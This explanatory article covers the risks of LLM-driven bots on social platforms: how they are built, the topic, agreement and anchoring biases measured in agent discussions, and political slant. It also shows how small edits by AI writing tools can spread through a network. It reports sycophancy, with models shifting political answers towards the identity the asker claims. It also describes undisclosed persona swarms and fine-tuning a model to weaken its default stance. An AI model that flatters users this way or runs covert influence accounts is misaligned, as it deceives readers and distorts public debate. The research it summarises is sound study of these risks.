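# Risks of LLM bots on social platforms: conversational bias, polarisation, manipulation and safeguards

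## What is an LLM bot, and what could go wrong when it joins a public discussion?

An LLM bot is a social media account that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write its posts. Some of these accounts disclose that they are automated, while others use an invented name and photograph to pass as people. They answer questions, sell things, make jokes and argue about politics. Because the model writes each post from scratch to fit the conversation, the wording may not reveal that the account is automated.

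The language model is the part of the bot that produces the text. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build such a model. During pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust the numbers when it makes mistakes, so that it gradually learns the patterns of language and a good deal about the world. During post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Either stage can unintentionally give the model leanings on contested questions.

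On its own, a language model only turns one text into another. It becomes an LLM agent when somebody gives it a role, a memory and the ability to act, such as by reading and posting messages. Engineers call the software that connects the model to these "scaffolding".

Social bots existed before LLMs. Ferrara (2026), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, defines them as automated software that mimics human behaviour on social media. This includes useful accounts that gather news or handle customer service, as well as accounts that spread disinformation. An LLM bot is a social bot whose posts are controlled by an LLM agent, whether or not anyone discloses this.

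### How a bot writes a reply

Suppose residents of a town are arguing online over whether to close the high street to cars, and Dana writes that the shops will lose trade. Another account in the thread, "Tom", is an LLM bot. Tom's scaffolding periodically checks the platform for new posts, and Dana's post triggers it by mentioning the high street. (A different bot might respond only when tagged.) The scaffolding then fetches her post and some of the messages above it as context for the model.

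Next, the scaffolding assembles the model's input. The operator's instructions come first: reply in under fifty words, stay civil, and mention the public consultation. The persona follows, describing the character Tom plays, such as a retired shopkeeper with a dry sense of humour. Notes from memory come after that, including one that Dana said last week she runs a bakery. The thread comes last. The model receives all of this as a single long text and writes Tom's reply as a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Each choice usually involves a little randomness, so the same input can produce a different reply on a second run. The scaffolding may check the draft against a filter. It then posts the reply under Tom's name and saves a note of the exchange for next time.

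Tom's reply will probably take some position on the high street. The operator may have written that position into the instructions. If not, the persona may suggest one (a retired shopkeeper would plausibly worry about trade), as may the opinions already in the thread, and any leaning the model acquired in training will also influence the reply. Leaving a topic out of the instructions therefore does not make a bot neutral on it. An operator cannot easily do without a persona either. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026) argues that fluent language alone does not make behaviour socially intelligible, and that an agent needs a defined role, spelled out in a persona description, before it can take a sensible part in social life.

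The scripted bots of the 2010s had no comparable ability. Ferrara recounts that the early ones followed fixed rules and reacted to keywords. Some generated text with a Markov chain, which picks each next word according to which words tended to follow the previous few in a sample text. Their output was repetitive, they posted far more often than people do, and they tended to follow many more accounts than followed them, so the first detection methods looked for those signs. A scripted Tom could have posted the same slogan about the high street two hundred times, but it could not have answered Dana's worry about her bakery. An operator who wanted to hold that conversation under a false name had to pay a person to type.

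*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that, unlike older copy-and-paste bots, have a lasting identity and a memory, and can vary their tone and adjust to people's responses as they come in. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) similarly describes LLM-driven bots as adapting both their language and their behaviour to resemble humans.

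### Who runs the bots, and who admits to it

Social platforms run some of the most visible LLM bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) contrasts Grok, which users on X can tag in any thread for a public answer in a deliberately humorous persona, with Meta AI on Instagram, which answers only in private chats. This difference matters because a public answer reaches everyone who reads the thread, including people who never asked for it. Outside companies and hobbyists also run declared bots on platforms they do not control. For example, the AI company Perplexity runs AskPerplexity, an automated account that replies to posts on X.

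Undisclosed bot accounts serve varied purposes. A political campaign may run them to make a position look popular, and a marketer may use them to praise a product. A researcher may not disclose the automation because people who knew of it would behave differently. In marketing, the same kind of account can be disclosed or undisclosed. *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Instagram has begun to distinguish AI-generated influencer profiles that label themselves from those that do not.

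Political operations also differ in how much of the work people still do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of automation. At the first, human operators use a model to draft, translate or vary posts. At the second, operators direct a set of synthetic personas, each with its own identity. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, swarms of agents revise their own intermediate goals. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come before fully autonomous ones, with people supplying local knowledge and credible accounts while the model supplies volume and translation. Hybrids make an LLM bot harder to define, since a real person may post text written by a campaign's model under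 their own name.

Agents that act for private individuals also make it harder to tell bots from human users. Someone who is short of time or unsure of the language might let an agent join a debate for them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that such agents could broaden civic participation if users clearly disclosed them and impersonated nobody. The person behind the account is real, but whether the opinions are theirs depends on how closely they instruct the agent and how much of its output they read.

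A notice that an account is an AI (AI-identity disclosure) does not tell users what the operator has instructed it to achieve, which would take a separate notice (intent disclosure). A bot can be openly labelled as an AI and still have instructions to steer every conversation towards one conclusion.

Some AI tools influence a discussion without posting anything themselves. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who drafts a mild post saying that AI might be useful for personalising education, then clicks a button to improve it. The tool returns an enthusiastic call to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student, which the user finds livelier and publishes. LinkedIn offered a post-improvement feature for more than two years. According to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026),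 LinkedIn replaced it with a proofreading tool that corrects grammar without changing the user's voice. X has a related feature that explains other people's posts to the reader. None of these tools is a bot, because a person is still the author of each post. But the same model may power both the tool and a bot, and its leanings then enter the discussion under real people's names, where no account label would reveal them.

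### Drift and manipulation

Two quite different things can go wrong, and an invented town dispute over a swimming pool is enough to show both.

In one version, the local newspaper adds an assistant to its comment pages to summarise debates and answer questions. The editor has no view on whether the town should build the pool and gives the assistant no instructions about it, but the model leans slightly towards public building projects. Week after week, its summaries present the case for the pool a little more warmly than the case against, and this influences some readers. By the spring, opinion has moved, although nobody lied and very likely nobody noticed the slant. The cause is a conversational bias, a systematic tendency that moves an agent's stated opinion regardless of the arguments presented to it. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*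 (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) distinguishes three such biases: a pull towards the model's default stance, a tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given, and a pull towards the opinion of whoever spoke first.

In the other version, a property developer who wants the site hires a firm to run forty accounts. One poses as a worried father, another as a retired swimming teacher, and another as a student who mostly posts about football. Over two months, each account starts to post doubts about the pool, in a different style and with different reasons, and the accounts reply approvingly to one another. Residents conclude that the town has turned against the plan. Every argument the accounts make could be sound, but residents are still deceived, because the forty people who seem to be making those arguments do not exist.

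The newspaper's editor would want to know about the bias and would probably correct it, so testing the assistant before and during its use is a promising remedy. A label would help little, because everyone already knows that the assistant is a machine and it is still biased. The developer's firm knows exactly what its accounts are doing and will not voluntarily test them for fairness or label them, so the remaining remedies are detection by the platform and enforceable rules.

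Bias and manipulation can overlap. An editor who learns of the lean and keeps it because it suits the paper is no longer innocent. The firm's forty accounts also carry their model's biases, which may help the script or work against it. Some harmful effects look like manipulation even though no one planned them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of products that developers have tuned for engagement and that end up reinforcing harmful beliefs. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues use intent to distinguish disinformation from misinformation, but acknowledge that both spread through the same channels. Intent does not show in a post, so an outside observer who sees only that the comments have turned for or against the pool cannot tell whether anyone meant it to happen.

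### Terms for influence, division and effect

Persuasion, the broadest term for influence, covers any attempt to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls it rational persuasion when the goals are open and the listener gets facts and reasons they can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses the listener's judgement, for example by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

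In public discussion, the most useful sign of manipulation is that the influence works by hiding its source, purpose or method. The forty accounts are manipulative by this measure even if everything they write about the pool is accurate. They would also fail Akbulut and colleagues' test for rational persuasion, because they hide their goals. Researchers disagree about exactly where legitimate influence ends. Ordinary advertising is a hard case because it is open about its purpose but less open about its methods. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so a manipulative attempt that changes nobody's mind can still be harmful because it tries to bypass people's reasoning.

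Polarisation of opinion means the spread of opinions in a population. If everyone in the town rates the pool from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for), polarisation is greatest when half the town answers 0 and half answers 10, and zero when everyone gives the same answer. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) points out that this shared answer may itself be extreme. A bot that persuaded the entire town to answer 10 would therefore eliminate polarisation, but people might still have strong objections to it. A wide spread also doesn't necessarily mean that the town is divided into camps. Answers distributed evenly from 0 to 10 have about the same spread as two clusters at 2 and 8, but only the clusters look like two sides.

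Affective polarisation is hostility towards the other camp, often together with favouritism towards one's own. It can rise while opinions stay the same. Survey researchers commonly measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other side or whether they would accept one of its members as a neighbour. *Estimating affective polarization on a social network* instead measures how much hostility grows with disagreement, so somebody who is equally rude to everyone does not count as affectively polarised. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the camps are. People can overestimate this distance, and *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) notes that such misperception feeds resentment even where the real differences are moderate.

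People who talk to bots may already differ from people who do not, so comparing the two groups alone cannot show whether a bot causes any of this. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people either to meet the bot or to join a control group that does not. With enough participants, the groups should start out alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a clear difference between them afterwards is good evidence of the bot's effect.

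Experiments use different questions and scales, so researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average, and dividing by it compares the change with the ordinary differences between people:

effect = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

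If support for the pool, now on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 50 in the control group and 55 among people who talked to a bot, and the standard deviation is 25, then the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58 per cent of it. *Veterinarians’ brief guide to confidence intervals, standardized effect size* describes a convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen that counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Cohen warned against applying these labels too broadly, since what counts as large depends on the field and the method.

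## Which biases does an LLM agent bring into a conversation?

An LLM agent may change its stated opinion during a discussion because the other side persuaded it or because the model already had a strong leaning in that direction. In both cases, the agent can concede points and post milder views, so researchers can't identify the cause from a single transcript. They therefore run many discussions from different starting opinions and look for shifts that recur whatever the other side argues.

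Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. They gave each of ten GPT-3.5 agents a persona with a name, age, job, political leaning and starting opinion. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported its reaction, which a separate model scored from -2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). Each of the 15 topics was a question with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy.

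The agents drifted towards the truth whatever their personas. Their average opinion ended at -1.33 when the statement under discussion was false and at +0.52 when it was true. Ten agents who all began by believing that global warming was a hoax ended at about -1.3, rejecting the claim. When Chuang and colleagues questioned agents repeatedly without letting them talk to each other, the answers still tended towards the truth, so the bias came at least partly from the model itself. Opinions stayed further apart when the researchers instructed each agent to dismiss anything that contradicted its beliefs.

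The agents rejected false statements much more firmly than they accepted true ones. If they were only attracted to the truth, the two averages should be equally far from neutral, on opposite sides. Chuang and colleagues suspected that training had focused more on refuting falsehoods than on endorsing truths. A general reluctance to agree with statements would produce the same pattern. To separate explanations like these, researchers need a formula for opinion change with a term for each.

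### Two agents, five rounds, twelve topics

Brockers and colleagues built such a formula from the simplest discussion, between two agents running on the same model. To give an agent an opinion, they had another copy of the model write a short monologue in the voice of someone who holds that opinion, then put the monologue into the agent's instructions. This usually worked, but in one case Llama was supposed to write an anti-vaccination monologue and instead explained the scientific consensus. The resulting agent scored +1.99 when it should have scored -2.

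The two agents then exchanged three-sentence messages for five rounds. After each step, the researchers asked both agents how far they agreed with a fixed statement, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They averaged the five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which made small changes in agreement visible. They then removed the question from the agents' context so it would not affect the rest of the discussion.

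The twelve statements fell into four groups:

- matters of scientific consensus: climate change, vaccination and the shape of the earth
- social controversies: the distribution of wealth, abortion and social media
- philosophical questions: the dangers of AI, whether morality requires belief in God, and free will
- matters of taste, such as pizza against sushi

Each statement also had a negated version ("Humans do not possess free will"). The six models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o-mini, the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, and DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral retrained to remove the usual alignment.

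### The formula for a shift in opinion

Let x be an agent's current opinion and y its partner's. The formula of Brockers and colleagues, in simplified notation, gives the shift to expect in the next round:

shift = a(y − x) + b(T − x) + c(2 − x) + d(F − x)

Every term has the same form, a strength multiplied by the distance between the agent's opinion and some target:

- **Interaction**, a(y − x), pulls the agent towards its partner. The further apart they are, the stronger the pull.
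- **Topic bias**, b(T − x), pulls it towards T, the model's own stance on the topic. The researchers estimate T from the discussions.
- **Agreement bias**, c(2 − x), pulls it towards +2, "strongly agree", whatever the statement says. If c is negative, the agent tends to disagree.
- **Anchoring bias**, d(F − x), pulls it towards F, the opinion that the first speaker held at the start. It applies only to the second speaker, and d can also be negative.

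The pulls weaken as the discussion goes on. After t rounds, the original strength of each pull is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where τ is a number of rounds that differs between pulls. If τ is 1, a pull has 37 per cent of its original strength in the second round and 14 per cent in the third. In the formula, actual shifts follow a bell curve around the expected shift.

An invented example shows how much the biases can contribute. An agent at -1 opens a discussion with an agent at +1. The interaction strength is 0.2, the topic bias is 0.3 towards +1.5, and the agreement bias is 0.1. Nothing has faded yet because this is the first round. The anchoring term does not apply because the agent at -1 spoke first.

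- Interaction: 0.2 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.4
- Topic bias: 0.3 × (1.5 − (−1)) = 0.75
- Agreement bias: 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3

The total is 1.45, which takes the agent from -1 to +0.45. If its partner had also been at -1, the interaction term would have been zero, and the agent would still have moved by 1.05. Anyone reading the exchange, though, would see an agent that came round to its opponent's side.

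We can use the same numbers to calculate the attractor, the opinion towards which the discussion moves from most starting points. Once the two agents agree with each other, only the biases act on them, and these balance at the attractor, +1.625, because 0.3 × (1.5 − 1.625) and 0.1 × (2 − 1.625) cancel out. The agents may not reach it if the pulls fade first.

### Why the statements come in two versions

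In this example the topic bias and the agreement bias push in the same direction. An observer who saw only this round could calculate their combined strength (0.4) and balance point (+1.625), but many pairs of biases would produce the same two numbers.

Negating the statement separates topic bias from agreement bias. An agent at −1 on the original should be at +1 on the negation, and its partner should be at −1. The topic target flips from +1.5 to −1.5, because a model that favours a claim should oppose its denial, but the agreement target stays at +2. The shift is now −0.4 from interaction, −0.75 from topic bias and +0.1 from agreement bias, a total of −1.05. The agent has therefore moved 1.05 towards agreeing with the original statement, compared with 1.45 before. Agreement bias accounts for the whole difference of 0.4, because its two targets lie four points apart on the original scale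 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Some models gave inconsistent answers even without a persona or a discussion. When Brockers and colleagues asked Mixtral directly, it scored +1 on the statement that humans possess free will and +1 on the statement that they do not. Grok scored -1 on the claim that social media has a positive impact on society and -1 on its negation. But on climate change, all six models agreed with the original statement and disagreed with its negation. Human survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so survey designers try to avoid agree/disagree questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting questions in yes/no format significantly changed language models' answers too, across several tasks and in English, German and Polish.

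### How the six models differed

The agents' positions shifted mostly in the first round or two. In every model except Grok, the two agents ended closer together than they began, usually near an attractor specific to the topic. In all six models, topic bias explained more of the shifts than any other single term. The attractors were strongest on topics where science has a settled answer and closer to zero on matters of taste.

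On questions with no settled answer, models can be biased in opposite directions. The table gives the estimated topic target T for five of the twelve statements. A dash means the data hardly constrained the estimate.

| Statement | Llama | Qwen | Mixtral | DolphinMixtral | GPT-4o-mini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is an important issue to address | +1.84 | +1.85 | +1.88 | +1.26 | +1.99 | – |
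| Social media has a positive impact on society | −1.93 | +1.42 | +1.34 | +0.83 | +1.89 | −1.79 |
| Artificial intelligence is dangerous | +1.60 | −1.04 | +0.23 | −1.03 | +0.97 | – |
| Humans possess free will | −1.99 | −0.07 | +1.21 | +0.36 | −1.69 | – |
| Pizza is better than sushi | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.21 | −0.64 | +0.95 |

An operator who switched a bot from Llama to GPT-4o-mini could therefore reverse its leaning on the topic of social media without changing the instructions. Asking the model for its opinion beforehand would be an imperfect check. The direct answers generally matched the targets, but Llama's answer on the benefits of social media was mildly positive (+0.78), while the topic pull in its discussions was firmly in the opposite direction.

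The other biases varied more. Agreement bias was strong in Llama, where it was comparable to topic bias and interaction, moderate in the two Mixtral models, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen. Anchoring was negative in every model except DolphinMixtral, so the second speaker tended to move away from the first speaker's opening position, although anchoring alone predicted very little. The anchor equals the partner's current opinion in the first round, and the anchoring effect fades quickly, so a negative value may mostly mean that the second speaker yields less at the start than the first speaker does.

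Interaction tended to outweigh topic bias in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the most capable of the six models. But these two also changed their opinions least, and Brockers and colleagues point out that interaction looks large in them partly because the biases are so small. The result therefore doesn't establish that better models respond to arguments while weaker ones follow their training. The two also differ from the rest in developer, training and hosting, so capability is only one possible explanation. A model that holds its assigned position suits an operator who wants a consistent persona, honest or not.

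### Uncertainty, and an attractor that moved

An average opinion of 0 can mean different things. The model may be certain that its answer is "neither agree nor disagree", or it may be spreading its probability across all five answers. Brockers and colleagues distinguish these cases with entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

entropy = the sum, over the five answers, of p × log₂(1/p)

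Here p is the probability of an answer. If one answer has all the probability, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and five give about 2.3, the maximum. Mixtral averaged 0.00 with an entropy of 0.00 when asked whether AI is dangerous, so it consistently chose the neutral answer. DolphinMixtral averaged −0.01 when asked whether abortions should be legal, but its entropy was 2.25, so its answers were close to random. An operator who looked only at the averages would think both models were balanced.

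Higher entropy in one round tended to be followed by more variable shifts in the next. The correlation was strong in Qwen (0.95) but too weak in Llama (0.38) to rule out chance. However, entropy accounted for only a small part of the scatter in any model.

If topic bias comes from training, further training should change it. Brockers and colleagues tested this on Mixtral using climate change messages from Telegram, a messaging platform where they found many views far from the scientific consensus. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort about 30,000 messages by opinion and selected 725 for each of the five points on the scale. They then fine-tuned a separate version of the model on each set, adjusting only 0.25 per cent of its parameters on a single graphics processor.

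The ordinary Mixtral did not adopt the role of climate sceptic. Its topic target was +1.29 even when its persona strongly disagreed that climate change mattered. Fine-tuning on 725 strongly dismissive messages lowered the target to −0.28. This closed almost half of the gap to −2 but did not turn the model into a committed denier. Someone who wants a bot to hold a fringe position can therefore weaken the default leaning of an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and retrain), although the test covered only one model and one topic.

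### Larger groups and newer models

Brockers and colleagues measured opinions by asking for a number, so the biases may affect how an agent fills in a questionnaire more than what it posts. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) instead scored the posts themselves by comparing each one with reference texts for and against the topic. They tested several standard formulas for opinion change on networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents, with and without a pull towards a fixed opinion specific to the model and topic. Including that pull reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Topic bias therefore also appears in what agents write, and in groups of more than two.

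All the models in these studies were fairly small. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested much newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Ten agents running on the same model discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent rated six statements, three worded in favour of subsidies and three against. An agent that agreed equally with all six would score exactly 0, so a tendency to agree with any statement would not be counted as support for subsidies.

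When the agents started with a mixture of opinions, the spread narrowed during discussion in every model. Among the Claude Opus 5 agents, the standard deviation fell from 0.47 to 0.16. It fell to 0.14 when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran the same agents through 20 rounds of the questionnaire without discussion, so the agents would have reached a consensus anyway. Discussion did bring the GPT-4.1 agents closer together, to 0.34, whereas without it they moved apart, to 0.60.

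Discussion mattered more when the researchers gave agents firmly committed personas. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds. When agents did discuss the issues, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still formed two separate camps, but only 60 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the side where they had started. The balance between a model's own drift and the influence of its partners therefore depends on both the model and how strongly the persona states its position. The experiment used two economic issues and three to five repetitions of each set-up. Agents in the no-discussion condition also wrote no posts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading other agents' posts from the effect of arguing a case.

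### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It differs from agreement bias because it depends on the person rather than the wording of a statement. Suppose a resident writes that the new swimming pool is a waste of money and asks whether the town should build it. Sycophancy pulls the answer towards no because the resident opposes the pool, while agreement bias pulls it towards yes because of how the question is worded.

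The formula of Brockers and colleagues has no separate term for sycophancy. Its interaction term includes any movement towards the partner, whether the partner made a good argument or the agent just gave way. A large interaction effect therefore does not prove that the agent is open-minded, because some of the effect may be sycophancy, which is itself a bias.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) combines three tests for sycophancy. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second counts how often it repeats the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. The third, called ELEPHANT, checks whether the model is too protective of the user's self-image, for example when someone describes a quarrel in which they behaved badly. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), early work by Perez and colleagues found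 that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, so more capable models are not necessarily less sycophantic.

The user's framing also affects how sycophantic a model is. *SyPS* (2026) kept the social situation the same and varied only how the user presented it. Answers tended to be more sycophantic when the user applied emotional pressure or asked for validation, and less so when the prompt warned against sycophancy or raised the opposing view. Some models were consistently sycophantic. Others were moderately sycophantic on a neutral prompt but changed a great deal under pressure, which a test using only neutral prompts would miss.

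A model's biases can also depend on how it is accessed. Developers usually connect a bot through an application programming interface (API), while most people know the same model from its chat website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models with the same prompts through both routes and found that social sycophancy differed between them. An operator who tries out a model on its website may therefore see a different level of sycophancy from the one the bot will show.

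### Political slant

On contested political questions, topic bias becomes political slant. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that language models tend to express liberal views on social issues and often libertarian ones on economics. More recent tests with free-text answers also find a lean to the left. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated leading models' answers to 200 questions from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did, although on a few issues most of the models leaned conservative.

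The lean also persists through longer exchanges. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through four-stage role-play and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, and no model moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but the difference from the centre was not statistically significant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while others find it the only right-leaning model of eight.

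A score near the centre may not reflect balance, because a model that responds to the format of a question more than to its content can give answers that average out to the middle of the scale without expressing any position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian tendency mainly in larger models that engaged reliably with the questions.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that LLMs have a fixed political slant. Törnberg and Schimmel gave standard political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and changed only one sentence, which stated the asker's political identity. On 500 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most sharply, the models' default answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 per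 cent of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, which put all six models to the right of centre.

Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had much less effect, raising the share to between 85 and 93 per cent. By the study's main measure, which compares the full distribution of answers, the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one. One explanation is that the models had less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel propose another, that the models' default answers were already adapted to a presumed liberal questioner. When asked which answer the person wanted, the models chose the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time by default, not far below the 87 per cent for a declared progressive.

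That second explanation is plausible but unproven. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's description of what the questioner wants may have little to do with how it produces its answer. They also found that the models with the strongest left lean shifted furthest right, which they interpret as a sign of adaptation. But six models are a small sample for such a correlation, and a model that starts further left must shift more to reach the same conservative answer. The evidence is stronger that a single sentence about the user can reverse the measured slant.

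A model's bias also depends on the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles to summarise. The smaller Qwen2.5 models over-represented the left, two of the Gemma-3 models drew more than 60 per cent of their output from the right, and all the models under-represented the centre. A newspaper that wants an assistant to summarise its comment pages would learn more from a test like this than from a political questionnaire, because a model can slant a summary through what it includes, without stating an opinion.

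### When the other party is a person

An LLM bot on a social platform mostly answers people, but some of the findings still apply fairly directly because they concern the model and not its partner. A bot's default position on a topic depends on the model its operator chose, and a persona may not keep that position fixed. If the biases are strongest in the opening rounds, as Brockers and colleagues found, they should matter most for a bot that has thousands of short exchanges, since each one starts again from the first round.

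Sycophancy makes the bot's position depend on who is asking. A bot's input contains the thread and sometimes notes on the user, either of which may reveal the user's politics. In a public thread, everyone else then sees an answer tailored to one person and takes it as the bot's general answer to the question.

Brockers and colleagues had no human participants, so their formula cannot predict how far a person and a bot would move towards each other. People also remember earlier arguments, lose patience and leave. Jiang, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of conversations between human participants and chatbots, and found that the chatbot's stance changed more than the human's. Personalising the chatbot increased both shifts, and exchanges about the participants' own experiences were the most likely to trigger them. A user may therefore shift a biased bot's stance during much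 of a conversation.

Brockers and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The results of Törnberg and Schimmel give little support to the idea that such models notice when they are going along with someone. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models they identify as reasoning models, changed most when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and only 14 to 15 per cent of their answers remained closer to those of Democrats. However, those were single answers to survey questions, and a discussion over several rounds could turn out differently.

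## Can a small bias shift the opinion of a whole network?

A bot that leans slightly towards one side of an issue may only slightly shift the opinion of each person it talks to. But others read those people's posts, so the effect can spread beyond the original conversation. Whether it grows or fades depends on how much weight members of the network give to one another's opinions and how firmly they hold their own.

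### Edits that add a slant

Researchers can measure the bias of an AI tool that polishes users' posts by comparing its output with the user's draft, which shows what the post would have said without the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models two tasks: improving tweets that people had written, and turning one-sentence arguments into posts. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

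Tsirtsis and colleagues used five classifiers per topic to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit. Each classifier converts a text into numbers that represent its meaning, then checks whether those numbers are closer to the average for texts in favour or the average for texts against. Together, the five classified about 87 per cent of the tweets correctly. They defined the bias of an edit as the score after it minus the score before. They left out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, because a user would be unlikely to publish them, but including them gave similar results.

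Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, shifted the tweets it edited towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". Punchier wording alone would not explain these shifts, because it would push supportive posts up and opposing posts down, and the two effects would roughly cancel in a sample with equal numbers of both. Party politics cannot explain the whole pattern either, since the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A general preference for approving language might explain part of it.

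A model's stated opinion only roughly predicted how it would edit posts (correlation 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked directly but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. The operator's instructions also affected the bias. Adding a conservative viewpoint to them weakened the bias in favour of abortion and sometimes reversed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a slant in X's post-explaining feature to a single guideline.

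### From one edit to a whole network

To work out what happens when other people read the edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions spread among people. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and then repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × first opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion perceived in others

Here λ (lambda) is stubbornness. At 1, people ignore everyone else, and at 0 they forget their own starting point. The average can give some neighbours more weight than others. Tsirtsis and colleagues placed an AI between writer and reader, so that what the reader perceives is

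perceived opinion = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The number ν is the opinion that the AI would leave unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that remains after the edit. The AI has the same effect as an extra neighbour who repeats ν to everyone in every round.

With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, ν = 0.7 and an average first opinion of 0.5, the first round of editing raises the average post by 0.04, to 0.54. Readers give 30 per cent of the weight to their first opinions, so their average opinion rises only to 0.528. But in the next round the tool edits posts that already reflect its earlier influence. The average opinion reaches 0.544 after the second round and 0.552 after the third, and eventually settles near 0.564.

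Tsirtsis and colleagues derived the final shift for a population in which everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive:

final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

In the example, the amplification factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6, so a bias of 0.04 grows to about 0.064. The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If people were more stubborn, with λ = 0.5, the same bias would shrink to 0.033. With λ = 0.1, it would grow to 0.129. A gentler tool with m = 0.9 has a higher amplification factor, about 1.9, but shifts the population less overall because its one-off bias is only 0.02.

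Real networks do not meet the conditions of this formula, because a few accounts have enormous audiences and not everyone uses the tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore simulated opinion change on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line edit with the edits they had measured for Gemma 3 12B, and applied these to a fixed share of users. In one scenario, the average opinion started out against abortion and stayed there when nobody used the tool. The more users adopted it, the further the long-run average moved towards support for abortion.

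Across different populations, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, but this is an extreme case. In the simple formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, so reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness (λ) of about 0.1. The simulation does not follow that limit exactly, but its shift also grew as users became less stubborn. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Because 8.9 is a ratio, the shift may still be small if the bias is very small.

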